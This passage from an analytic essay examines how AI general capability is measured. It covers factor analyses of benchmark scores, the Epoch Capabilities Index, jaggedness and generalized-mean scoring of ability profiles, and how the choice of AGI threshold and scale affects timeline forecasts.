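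A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the real scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which cover only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. That is enough because the benchmarks have models in common. If models A and B were tested on one benchmark, and B and C on another, researchers can use the formula to compare A with C. For the public index, Epoch AI rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150.

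Ho and colleagues treat a model's capability as a single number. They say this assumption is false and that they chose it for simplicity. The evidence for a general factor is that their formula still works well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, its predictions accounted for 81% of the variation on average. Some of its errors followed a pattern. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the image benchmark.

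Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved linearly, by about 0.55 units a year. The shape of this trend depends on the choice of units, though, because an exponential version of the scale would fit the same scores equally well.

Epoch AI's follow-up, *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, applies principal component analysis to the data behind the index. The first component explains about half of the variance, well below the 75% and 79% in the other studies. One likely reason is that Epoch's benchmarks are more varied, and include video, games and operating a computer as well as written questions. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* presents an alternative version of the index without a single scale.

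### A possible decline since 2024

Krakauer asked whether the general factor has changed over time. He collected published scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. More than half of the possible scores were missing, so most of his analysis uses smaller sets of benchmarks for which enough models had every score.

The main set has five benchmarks: general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, coding and graduate-level science. Nineteen models had scores on all of them, and the first component held 90% of the variance. To express this as a number of dimensions, Krakauer uses a formula for effective dimensionality:

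d = (sum of the eigenvalues)² / (sum of the squared eigenvalues)

d is 1 if all the variance lies in one component and 5 if it is spread evenly over five. The published eigenvalues are 4.50, 0.35, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.03. The square of their sum (5.03) is 25.30, and the sum of their squares is 20.39, so d = 25.30/20.39, or about 1.24. Krakauer writes in one passage that d rises to 1.9 as reasoning models arrive, but this can't be right for the full set of 19 models, because it doesn't fit the eigenvalues and he gives 1.23 elsewhere.

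Krakauer found the decline in his title by splitting the models by release date. On four benchmarks (the same five without graduate science), the first component accounted for 92% of the variance among models released from March 2023 to March 2024. That share fell to 80% for models from the next six months and 64% for those released after that, when companies began to release reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Krakauer attributes the decline to developers starting to specialise after they had all taken the same approach of training bigger models on more text.

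The last figure comes from four models scored on four benchmarks. Scores from so few models and benchmarks can vary in only a few directions, so the first component would account for around 60% of the variance on average even if the scores were random. Krakauer treats the result as descriptive and acknowledges that he can't confirm a second factor.

The better evidence for a decline comes from the five-benchmark set, where the share fell from 92% in the first of these periods to 77% in the second. But each period had only seven models, and specialisation isn't the only possible explanation. As models approach full marks on a benchmark, the differences between them shrink, and more of the remaining variation comes from luck or flawed questions, which alone would weaken the correlations. When Krakauer pooled the models from all periods, the first component on the four benchmarks fell only from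 a peak of 95.5% to 93.3%.

Krakauer also subtracted the first component from the scores. Seven of the ten correlations between the five benchmarks became negative, and the average of all ten was −0.24. He concluded that models gain in one skill at the expense of another. But the subtraction would produce negative correlations even without a trade-off. The first component here is almost a plain average of the five scores, so the remainders left after subtracting it must add up to about zero for each model. Five remainders that vary equally and always add up to zero have an average correlation of exactly −0.25.

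Competition mathematics still correlated with graduate science, at 0.59, and school arithmetic with coding, at 0.53. This suggests that narrower groups of skills exist below the general factor, much as they do in people.

The current version of *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) cites the fall to 64% and the trade-offs as evidence that scaling has produced specialisation rather than generality, but neither result can support that conclusion.

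### Other explanations for the correlations

Among children aged four to sixteen, shoe size correlates strongly with vocabulary because both increase with age. Release dates could likewise explain why AI benchmark scores correlate. A model from 2025 beats one from 2019 at nearly everything, so any set of scores that includes models from both years will show high correlations between benchmarks. Epoch AI gives this as a reason for caution about its own figures.

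Krakauer tested this explanation by fitting a trend line over time to each benchmark and keeping only the amount by which each model beat or missed the trend. The correlations between benchmarks all stayed positive, averaging 0.71, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. Time therefore explains some of the general factor but far from all of it, since models that are unusually good at mathematics for their release date also tend to be unusually good at coding and science.

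Model size is another candidate. Kearns studied 4,395 openly available models on 19 sets of questions, including logic puzzles, sarcasm and film recommendations. One factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the sets shared, and bigger models tended to score higher on it. Kearns argues that this factor was largely a stand-in for size. This is a problem of construct validity, which is whether a test measures what its users say it measures. A score described as "general capability" may mostly reflect the number of adjustable values in a model, which can be counted without benchmarks.

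After Kearns removed the effect of size from each score, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, which is about the level found in people and still needs an explanation. When Kearns built size into the statistical model and also put the scores on a logistic scale like Epoch's, the dominant factor split into two large ones and a smaller one. A version with the logistic scale but without size split in almost the same way, so the change of scale seems to have caused most of the split. Its effect isn't consistent across studies, since a similar transformation in *One Capability or Many* made the first component larger.

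Even a perfect match between the general factor and model size would not show that the general factor is an illusion. Larger models might be better at everything because size gives them general ability, just as more muscle helps people lift almost anything. The match would matter more for forecasts, because a general factor that comes from size might weaken once developers start improving their models in other ways.

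Training data could link abilities too. Most language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text that include law, medicine, poetry and code, so more and cleaner text improves a model in all of these subjects at once. Companies also know which benchmarks their customers look at, and can prepare their models for all of them.

The largest samples are weaker evidence than their size suggests, because many of the models are variants of the same originals. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,272 models on 56 subjects from MMLU and found a median correlation of 0.916. About 2% of those models came from the official accounts of major developers. Users had made the rest, mostly from a small number of originals. If one original happens to be good at both history and biology, hundreds of its variants will be too.

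### Abilities that the statistics miss

Correlations come from differences between models, so they can't be used to study an ability that every model has or that every model lacks. If all 156 models in a study score zero on some task, the scores don't vary and the task drops out of the analysis. The ADeLe Team, researchers who score AI systems on 18 abilities chosen in advance, make this a central objection to factor analysis of AI. They add that the human population is stable enough for the method to work, whereas the population of AI models changes every few months.

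A first component that explains 79% of the variance does not show whether current AI lacks some ingredient of general intelligence, because it would look the same if every model lacked that ingredient. Benchmark designers have also tended to test what models can at least attempt. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced a benchmark that uses a complex board game to test whether AI systems learn from experience, and reported that they struggle, a weakness that an analysis of older benchmarks could not have revealed.

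Language models can have only one to three underlying abilities and still be jagged, meaning uneven compared with the human profile, although the ADeLe Team also think these two claims are inconsistent. Suppose three models score 60, 70 and 80 in mathematics and 10, 15 and 20 in vision. The two sets of scores have a correlation of 1. If people score 50 in mathematics and 90 in vision, all three models are above the human level in mathematics and far below it in vision, so abilities that rise together can still cross the human level many years apart.

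Researchers can also find a general factor within a narrow set of tests, but it may not be the same factor that other studies find. *AGC-Bench* (2026) tested the creativity of 83 models in six domains, and one factor explained 81.5% of the variance. After the researchers removed whatever they could predict from the models' skill at letter puzzles, a test of reasoning by analogy, a single factor still explained 76.8% of the remaining variance. They infer that creativity is not just reasoning. But a single puzzle test measures reasoning imperfectly, so some of the remaining variance would still reflect reasoning ability, and the result is consistent with either one general ability or two.

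### "Deep" and "contingent" worlds

Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, and developers can only raise that ability, which improves the model at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many independent abilities, and developers must work on each separately. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do a bit of everything, so developers pay for all of this work.

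Krakauer's correction for release dates can't distinguish between these possibilities, because two models released in the same month may come from companies with very different budgets, and the richer company can afford to work on more skills.

AI abilities have sometimes risen together and sometimes separately. Deep Blue and AlphaGo each mastered one board game and could do nothing else, whereas early language models overtook specialised programs at one language task after another.

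Epoch AI sees a little evidence for the contingent world in the second component of its data. This component gives positive weights to benchmarks where an AI agent operates a computer or does office work, and negative weights to video, visual physics and very hard mathematics. Epoch named it "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and its models became excellent at agentic coding but not exceptional at advanced mathematics. In a purely deep world, the work on coding would have improved their mathematics just as much.

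Claudiness is weak evidence, as Epoch acknowledges. The component only just passed the comparison with random data, and Epoch had to fill gaps in its table with estimates based on similar models. A mostly deep world with a little room for specialisation would also fit the data.

Epoch proposes finding a benchmark that measures something unusual, which no developer has trained for, and checking whether it correlates with general capability. It should correlate in the deep world but not in the contingent world, because no developer has invested in that skill. The test is difficult because outsiders don't know what developers have trained for. Epoch also suspects that people focus more on benchmarks where the best models do badly, which would make the contingent world look more likely than it is.

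Haznitrama and colleagues have run something close to this test. They adapted three tests that psychologists use on people and gave them to ten models. The combined score correlated at 0.86 with the models' average on standard benchmarks, as expected in the deep world. One part used Raven's matrices, which psychologists regard as a classic measure of reasoning in people. The test-taker works out which figure completes a grid of patterns. When the models saw the grids as images, their scores correlated with the benchmark average at only 0.09, but with ten models the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7.

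An experiment would be more direct than any comparison of finished models, which differ in size, data and budget all at once. A developer could train a copy of a model further on coding alone, then compare it with the original on mathematics, vision and other skills left out of the extra training. Improvement in all of these skills would be evidence for the deep world, while improvement only in coding would favour the contingent one. A result in between would show how far skills carry over.

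A 2023 study by Burnell and colleagues gives an early hint that AI abilities don't always rise together. Models with extra training in following instructions tended to score higher on the reasoning factor and lower on the language modelling factor. The models also differed in other ways, so the extra training may not have caused this pattern. If it did, the pattern would be hard to explain with a single underlying ability.

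In the deep world, a forecaster can extrapolate general capability and expect untested abilities to improve with it. In the contingent world, Epoch expects AI to keep improving quite generally, but only while developers can afford to work on each skill. Extrapolating the index then partly means forecasting their budgets, and an ability that no customer will pay for could lag behind even if the index keeps rising.

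## How an uneven profile becomes one score

To build its index, Epoch AI infers an underlying capability from whatever benchmarks exist. Other researchers first list the abilities that general intelligence should include, then test a system on each one. This gives a profile of scores, and anyone who wants a single "AGI score" has to choose a rule for combining them. One reasonable rule can put a system more than halfway to AGI while another gives the same system a zero.

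### Ten abilities with equal weights

In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues published a definition of AGI with a scoring system. They took their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of factor analyses of human test scores. The theory places broad abilities, such as reasoning and visual processing, beneath a general factor and divides them into dozens of narrower ones. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) explains that Hendrycks and colleagues started with the 16 broad abilities in one standard version, dropped six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch, and made ten from the rest. Each of the ten is worth ten points, and they treat a score of 100 as AGI.

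| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The tests of memory storage check whether a system retains new information. A tester might ask the system what they discussed yesterday, or ask it to format a balance sheet to a standard they agreed on earlier in the week. GPT-5 scored zero on all of these tests. Retrieval means using knowledge the system already has, and GPT-5 lost points there for making up facts.

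GPT-5 can write a page in seconds, but slower work on other tasks lowers its speed score. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025), Adam Khoja, who worked on the definition, and Laura Hiscott report that GPT-5 was much faster than people at reading, writing and arithmetic but slower at some tasks involving images, sound or operating a computer. Reading speed is worth one point, and a system gets no more than that even if it reads a thousand times faster than a person. The scoring therefore limits how far a superhuman strength can make up for a weakness elsewhere.

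These scores are now old. The website for Hendrycks and colleagues' definition has scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model*, published in November 2026, still uses the 2025 figures. Newer models would probably score above zero on some of the abilities where GPT-5 scored zero. One of these is adaptation, the ability to work out an unstated rule from feedback. The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 tests something similar by placing an agent in unfamiliar environments without instructions. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it with the standard test software, and 99.9% with software that preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next. Neither figure can be converted into points on the Hendrycks scale, so the latest score on that scale is still the 57% for GPT-5, a model from August 2025.

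### Strengths that cover a zero

Adding ten equally weighted scores amounts to taking their arithmetic mean. This is a compensatory rule, because a high score on one ability makes up for a low score on another. Under a non-compensatory rule, such as the geometric mean, a serious weakness holds the total down however good the other scores are. The geometric mean of three scores is the cube root of their product. The harmonic mean penalizes low scores even more, and is the number of scores divided by the sum of 1/score.

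| Scores on three abilities | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 60, 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 90, 80, 10 | 60 | 42 | 24 |
| 90, 90, 0 | 60 | 0 | 0 |

All three systems have the same arithmetic mean. The last one's geometric mean is zero because it has a score of zero, and raising its two good scores to 100 would not change that.

Which rule is better depends on whether strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. A pub quiz team that is hopeless at sport can still win on history, but a surgeon's steady hands can't make up for knowing no anatomy. Hendrycks and colleagues seem to think intelligence is more like surgery, since they compare it to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power, yet they add up the scores. They admit that a system could score 90% with zero for memory storage and be badly impaired by "amnesia", and they recommend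 publishing the profile alongside the total.

The same choice comes up within a single test. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) gave 18 models elementary questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. In November 2026 the five best models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right, but they averaged 85.8% when a family counted only if a model succeeded consistently across variants and repeated attempts. About 73% of all wrong answers involved visual perception, so vision was still a weak spot more than a year after GPT-5.

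### A score that punishes weak abilities

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, avoids picking a single rule by using a whole family of them, known as generalized means:

M_p = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s_n^p) / n)^(1/p)

- s₁ to s_n are the scores on n abilities, from 0 to 100.
- p determines how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. Lower values punish weak abilities more.
- p = 1 gives the arithmetic mean and p = −1 the harmonic mean.
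- At p = 0 the formula breaks down, but as p approaches 0 it approaches the geometric mean, which Fourati uses there.
- As p falls towards minus infinity, M_p approaches the lowest score in the profile.

Fourati plots M_p for every p from −1 to 1 and takes the average height of the curve as the final score. If a system scores the same on everything, the curve is flat and the final score equals that shared score. Uneven scores make the curve drop as p decreases, which pulls the final score below the system's ordinary average.

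On this measure GPT-4 falls from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5 falls from 58% to 24%. Fourati's starting figure of 58% is one point above the published total. GPT-5's profile contains a zero, so its true geometric mean is zero. Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny positive number to avoid this, and gets 16%. A number a thousand times smaller would have given 8%. The final score of 24% is much less sensitive to this choice, and would still be about 22% with a real zero. Hendrycks and colleagues worry about a system with full marks on nine abilities and nothing for storage. Its score would fall from 90% to below 40%.

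The choice of rule also affects how large an improvement looks. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% on memory storage and is otherwise unchanged. With the figures in the table above, the arithmetic mean rises from 57% to 60%, while the geometric mean rises from zero to 54%.

Fourati penalizes imbalance because human abilities depend on each other. Reasoning, for instance, needs working memory. This is true, but it does not clearly justify changing the formula. If a memory failure impairs a system's reasoning, its reasoning score should already be low, and a stricter mean counts the same failure again. The argument is stronger for tasks that no single test covers, such as a month-long project that needs memory, planning and vision throughout.

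Fourati also observes that two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a 2025 set of reasoning puzzles, which is closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak evidence for the 24% figure, because scores depend on how hard the designers made the puzzles, and an easier set could have produced scores near 58%.

Stricter rules are also very sensitive to how someone divides the abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues split long-term storage and retrieval into two abilities, while the standard list of 16 treats them as one. If they had kept them as one and averaged GPT-5's two scores, the model would have had 20% for long-term memory and no zeros. Over the resulting nine abilities, its arithmetic mean would have risen only from 57% to 61%, but its geometric mean would have risen from zero to 54%.

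Dividing abilities more finely has the opposite effect. When Fourati applied the geometric mean inside each ability, GPT-5's auditory score fell from about 60% to nearly zero, because the model got full marks for recognising speech but none for phonetics, rhythm or musical judgement. Fourati concludes that even 24% is generous, but the rule is too harsh at this level, since many people who can't keep a beat hear perfectly well. A well-educated adult who has been blind from birth would also get a geometric mean of zero, despite clearly having general intelligence.

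A system that scores 100 on every ability scores 100 under any of these means. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) reads the Hendrycks definition as requiring parity with people across the whole profile, so an uneven system fails whatever its average. On this reading, the choice of mean affects only how far a system appears to be from AGI. If a forecaster sets the threshold below 100, the choice can also affect whether a system qualifies. Khoja, who gives even odds of AGI by the end of 2028, counts any score above 95%, which a system could reach with full marks on nine abilities and little more than half marks on memory storage.

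### The jaggedness index

A total can also be supplemented with a measure of how uneven the profile is. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose one for Google DeepMind. They first convert the model's score on each task into a clipped z-score:

z′_i = max(−C, min(C, (x_i − μ_i) / σ_i))

- x_i is the model's score on task i.
- μ_i and σ_i are the average and standard deviation of human scores on that task.
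- C is a cap, such as 3, which stops one hugely superhuman result from dominating.

The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of these z-scores across the N tasks:

J = √((1/N) × Σ (z′_i − z̄′)²), where z̄′ is their average

An index of 0 means that the model is above or below people by the same amount on every task. The index doesn't measure how good the model is, so a system that is equally terrible at every task also gets 0.

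Morris and colleagues give an example with two tasks, the AIME mathematics contest and the ARC-AGI-1 visual puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20 on AIME, against a human average of 6.24 and a standard deviation of 3.5, so its z-score is (13.20 − 6.24)/3.5 = 1.99. On the puzzles it scored 41%, against a human average of 64.2% and a standard deviation of 22.8, so its z-score is −1.02. With only two tasks, the index is half the gap between the z-scores, or 1.50. The later Gemini 3 Pro had z-scores of 2.29 and 0.47, and an index of 0.91.

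People are uneven too. As a rough comparison, if human scores on the two tests followed bell curves with a correlation of 0.5, about 7% of people would have an index at least as high as Gemini 3 Pro's 0.91, and fewer than 1 in 300 would reach Gemini 2.5 Pro's 1.50.

Morris and colleagues intended the two tasks to illustrate the method, and the results don't prove a trend towards smoother AI. Part of the fall in the index comes from the mathematics contest's maximum score of 15, which left Gemini 2.5 Pro much less room to improve in mathematics than on the puzzles. Full marks on both tests would still give an index of 0.47, because a perfect score is further above the human average on one test than on the other. The human baseline for mathematics also comes from a contest for strong students, while the puzzle baseline comes from a broader group. Compared with ordinary adults, both models would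 probably reach the cap of 3 in mathematics, which would make their indices about 2.01 and 1.26.

### Whether human categories suit machines

All these scores depend on a list of abilities, and psychologists drew up the usual lists by studying how people differ. The same test may measure a different ability in a machine. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models in 2025 scored 15 to 40 points higher on the grid puzzles of Raven's matrices when they received them as text instead of images, so for those models the image version was largely a test of vision.

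Lists based on human psychology can also leave out abilities that people lack, which Morris and colleagues call an "anthropomorphization trap". Even researchers who start from the same theory can disagree about what belongs in the total. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also draws on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, but gives half of its generality score to sensing and movement. A program with full marks for reasoning and none for sensing or movement would get 50%.

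In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, proposed a different list of ten, which they call cognitive faculties. Eight are basic:

- perception
- generation, which means producing outputs such as speech, text and actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, which means monitoring and controlling one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and suppressing impulses

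The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Mathematics and literacy are not separate faculties in this list, although they supplied 20 of GPT-5's 57 points on the Hendrycks scale. GPT-5 averaged 46% on the other eight abilities. Choosing which abilities to list therefore also sets their weights, even when every listed ability counts equally.

Burnell and colleagues propose scoring each faculty separately, without combining the scores into a total. They want to give AI systems and a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education the same unpublished tasks, then report the percentage of people each system beats on each faculty. Few suitable tests exist for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition, so the researchers announced the framework together with a public contest to build them.

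One possible result is a system that beats the median person on all ten faculties. If human scores followed bell curves and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, only 1 person in 11 would do the same. Under the same assumptions, a system just above the median on every faculty would beat only about 1 person in 11 on all ten, even though it would beat half of people on each.

Burnell and colleagues accept that some human faculties may not matter for machines, and that machines already have abilities people don't, such as perceiving the world by lidar, which measures distance with lasers. They argue for a human standard because people are the key reference point for generality. Most forecasts also use a human standard, including those from the 2023 survey of AI researchers and from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. Checking such a forecast requires measuring people as well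 as machines.

That reply is a reason to compare AI with people, but not to divide the mind into human faculties. Morris and colleagues suggest that a profile could instead list practical skills, such as coding and writing, or the tasks people use AI for. Such a list would be easier for an employer to interpret, though it could run to thousands of items and would need revising as jobs change. A forecaster could then measure AI against people at preparing accounts or diagnosing a fault without deciding whether either task depends on attention, memory or a faculty psychologists haven't named.

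## Whether one date needs one scale

A forecaster can ask when AI will prepare a company's accounts without having any theory of intelligence. "AGI by 2034" is harder to pin down because it names no task, and a short argument concludes that such a date isn't about anything definite:

1. A date for AGI needs a threshold, some point at which AGI has arrived.
2. A threshold needs a single scale of intelligence to sit on.
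3. Intelligence has no single scale.
4. So a pure AGI timeline, which names no abilities, tasks or effects, has no definite subject.

The case against the linear model gives good reasons to think that no single scale of intelligence holds for all purposes. But the argument also depends on the false claim that a threshold requires such a scale. Several workable thresholds don't require one, and a pure timeline is vague because its author hasn't chosen among them.

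A single scale wouldn't settle the date, because forecasters would still have to decide which point on it counts as human level. *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?*, a 2025 post in the newsletter AGI Friday, describes the worry that the whole human range, from village idiot to supergenius, is a narrow band that AI might cross before anyone noticed. If so, the choice of point hardly matters. But if AI takes fifteen years to cross the band, "human level by 2034" could be right for the bottom of the range and fifteen years too early for the top.

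### How sharp a threshold has to be

The post compares the arrival of AGI to the moment when a growing child becomes smarter than a chimpanzee. Nobody could name the day, but a parent who predicted that it would happen within ten years would be right. Likewise, a rough date for AGI can be right even if the threshold is too vague for a precise one.

Toner explains why the vagueness has become more of a problem. She calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. When AI could do only narrow jobs, every definition was far off in roughly the same direction, and if AI had then improved evenly, it might have met them all at about the same time. Instead, its abilities turned out to be jagged, and Toner thinks the best systems now meet some definitions but fall well short of others. She points to serious people who declared in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026 that AGI had been achieved, while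 others put it a decade or more away.

If AI meets the common definitions of AGI one by one over twelve years, a forecast of "some time this century" is still useful, but "2034, give or take two years" means little until the forecaster says which definition they mean.

### Thresholds that need no single scale

The AGI Friday post defines the arrival of AGI as the point when people can no longer find any way in which AI is dumber, less capable or less agentic than humans. Checking this requires comparing AI with humans on each ability separately, and the results don't need to be added together.

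The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, whose objections helped develop the post's argument, replied that AI will always have some odd weakness. However skilled it becomes, Easwaran expects it to do some things that look incredibly dumb to us and really are bad for it. Capable people have such weaknesses too, and Easwaran's example is Elon Musk falling for conspiracy theories. People also learn to work around their weaknesses, for instance by turning on the light when they enter a dark room, and AI systems may do the same.

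Easwaran's objection defeats the strict version of the threshold. Humans would fail the same test against chimpanzees, a point conceded in the post, even though chimpanzees survive only because humans let them. The post also refers to "blatant" deficiencies. AI could meet a threshold that counted only those, but people would have to agree on which deficiencies were blatant.

A fixed list avoids the endless search for weaknesses. The forecaster might name ten abilities and set a human standard for each, so that AGI arrives when one system meets all ten. The lists from Hendrycks and colleagues and from Google DeepMind could both be used this way. Testers must be able to tell whether the system meets each standard, but they never have to decide how to weigh memory against vision.

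That advantage disappears if the forecaster relaxes the rule to nine abilities out of ten. The result then depends on how someone divided the list, since splitting memory into two abilities gives a system with poor memory two failures instead of one. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition has the same weakness because its 90% standard counts tasks, and somebody has to decide whether answering email is one task or several.

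A forecaster can also name a particular task or effect. Sarma and colleagues collect several examples, including AI that automates nearly all AI research, AI that makes discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, and AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Forecasting any of these doesn't require a view about what intelligence is. But a narrow system might do a single task, as Deep Blue did with chess. A narrow system is less likely to transform a whole economy, but economic effects can arrive long after the technology. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity.

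### The last ability to arrive

If AGI requires every ability on a list, it arrives when the last one reaches human level. Suppose five abilities reach human level in 2026, 2027, 2027, 2029 and 2036. AGI then arrives in 2036, even though four of the five would be in place in 2030 and the average score might already look excellent.

Uncertainty about the dates pushes AGI back further. Suppose a forecaster gives each of the five abilities an 80% chance of reaching human level by 2030. If the abilities are certain to arrive together, the chance of AGI by 2030 is also 80%. If their arrival times are independent, the chance is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The table extends the example to other years, and its fourth column uses bell curves to give the arrival times a correlation of 0.5.

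| By | Each ability | All five, arriving together | All five, correlation 0.5 | All five, independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 60% | 60% | 25% | 8% |
| 2030 | 80% | 80% | 51% | 33% |
| 2032 | 90% | 90% | 71% | 59% |

Each ability is more likely than not to arrive before 2028. AGI reaches a 50% chance in about 2030 if the correlation is 0.5, and in about 2031 if the abilities are independent. So a forecaster who gives the date of a typical ability as the date of AGI will be several years too early unless the abilities arrive together. For an 80% chance of AGI by 2030 with independent abilities, each ability would need about a 96% chance of arriving by then.

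A threshold that forbids all weaknesses gets harder to meet as the list of abilities grows. If there were 1,000 independent abilities and AI had a 99.9% chance of matching people on each, it would have only a 37% chance of matching them on all 1,000.

We can't use the high correlations between benchmark scores to choose a column of the table, because they come from comparing models with one another, whereas the table depends on what the forecaster doesn't know about future dates. A chip shortage or a ban on large training runs would delay all five abilities, which is one reason to expect them to arrive early together or late together. But if four abilities need only more computing power and the fifth needs an idea nobody has had, learning that the four will arrive early should barely change the forecast for the fifth.

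If intelligence consists of several separate abilities, a forecast date for AGI is still meaningful, but the date can be later and much harder to estimate.

### What a trend line needs

A threshold settles what would count as AGI. Many forecasters predict when AI will reach it by extending a trend, which requires more than a ranking. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on measuring AI progress, uses temperature to explain the problem. One more degree Celsius is always the same amount hotter, so it makes sense to ask whether a room is warming steadily. But one more point on a benchmark may be a small gain in ability or a huge one, so a straight line fitted to benchmark scores could give the wrong date.

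The same measurements of METR's time horizon can give very different forecasts depending on how we assume it grows, even though its units look solid. At 50% success, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had a horizon of 719 minutes. Suppose the target is a month of work, or about 10,000 minutes. If every release adds 426 minutes, as this one did, the target is (10,000 − 719)/426, or about 22 releases away. If every release instead multiplies the horizon by 2.45, the target is log(10,000/719)/log(2.45), or about three releases away. Two data points are far too few for a real forecast, and Opus 4.6 was somewhat above the trend.

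Across many models, the horizon has grown exponentially, so the shorter wait is the better guess. The essay objects to treating the minutes as a measure of capability. If they were one, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5, which is hard to believe.

The essay suggests that the exponential trend comes partly from how long tasks take people. As a task gets harder for someone, the time they need grows explosively, so steady gains in ability would let AI complete tasks that take people exponentially longer. How long a task takes also depends on who does it. METR found that its own engineers were about ten times faster than its usual test-takers on tasks from maintaining METR's code.

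This is a strong objection to treating the graph as a measure of intelligence, but a weaker one to extrapolating it. A forecaster needs a scale on which progress has been regular, but it doesn't have to be the true scale of capability. If the horizon keeps doubling every four months, we can predict when it will reach a month, whether or not it measures intelligence.

The graph can't show which horizon counts as AGI, though on a fast exponential even a large disagreement about this may not matter much. The essay mentions forecasters who extend the trend to horizons of about 3 to 125 years. AI would get from the low end of that range to the high end in 22 months if the horizon doubled every four months, and in more than five years if it doubled every year.

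The Epoch Capabilities Index assumes an S-shaped curve when it converts benchmark scores into capability, and this assumption determines its intervals. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, rising from 27% to 50% counts as one unit, and so does rising from 73% to 88%. Epoch also tried a nearly straight line, which fitted the data about equally well. The choice makes little difference overall, since the index correlates at about 0.97 with a plain ranking of the models.

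A bigger concern in the essay is that the benchmarks themselves have changed. Those released since the start of 2024 separate models about 1.5 times as sharply, on average, as the older ones, and many of them test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. They appeared at about the time companies began releasing reasoning models. The index and METR's time horizon both sped up in 2024. These could be two independent signs of faster progress or the same artefact in both measures, because METR's task suite moves from very short software actions to longer tasks at around the same point. The essay describes its evidence for an artefact as far from conclusive, but if there is one, dates that extend the steeper slope since 2024 are too early.

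### An index with four axes

A single scale fits much worse when people are added to an index of AI models. Most people get nearly full marks on abstract visual puzzles and do little better than guessing on graduate science questions, while many models do the reverse. If each person or model has one capability score and each test has one difficulty, no choice of numbers can reproduce both patterns.

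In September 2026, researchers published a version of Epoch's index with four axes to deal with this. They treated nine groups of people, from the average person to committees of experts, as extra test-takers alongside the AI models. The expected score of a test-taker on a benchmark is roughly:

score = c + (1 − c) × σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

- θ₁ to θ₄ are the test-taker's four abilities.
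- a₁ to a₄ are the benchmark's loadings, which determine how much each ability counts on it.
- d is the benchmark's difficulty.
- c is the score from pure guessing, such as 0.25 on an exam with four options per question.
- σ is the same S-shaped curve as in Epoch's index.

When the weighted sum of the abilities equals the difficulty, the curve gives one half, so the expected score on the four-option exam is 62.5%. The formula is compensatory: because it adds the abilities, a high level of one can make up for a low level of another. The researchers also tried a version in which a benchmark needs all its abilities at once, but the calculation did not converge.

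Only 6% of the possible scores exist, and the average test-taker has about six scores. With so little data, repeated runs of the calculation produced different sets of axes. The researchers made the results consistent by assuming that experts are at least as good as generalists on every ability, and that each new model in a family, such as Claude Opus, is probably better than the last. Both assumptions are reasonable, but the first builds in the ranking of experts above generalists on every axis, so that ranking isn't a finding.

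The researchers named the axes after the benchmarks that depend most purely on each:

| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Main forecast for the best AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract and visual puzzles | Level with domain experts by spring 2027, past top performers by mid-2028 |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Graduate science, hard mathematics | Already past every human group |
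| Agentic capabilities | Long software and office tasks | Level with skilled generalists in about September 2026, past expert committees by mid-2027 |
| Legacy question answering | Older tests, mostly from before 2024 | None, because nobody has run these tests on the newest models |

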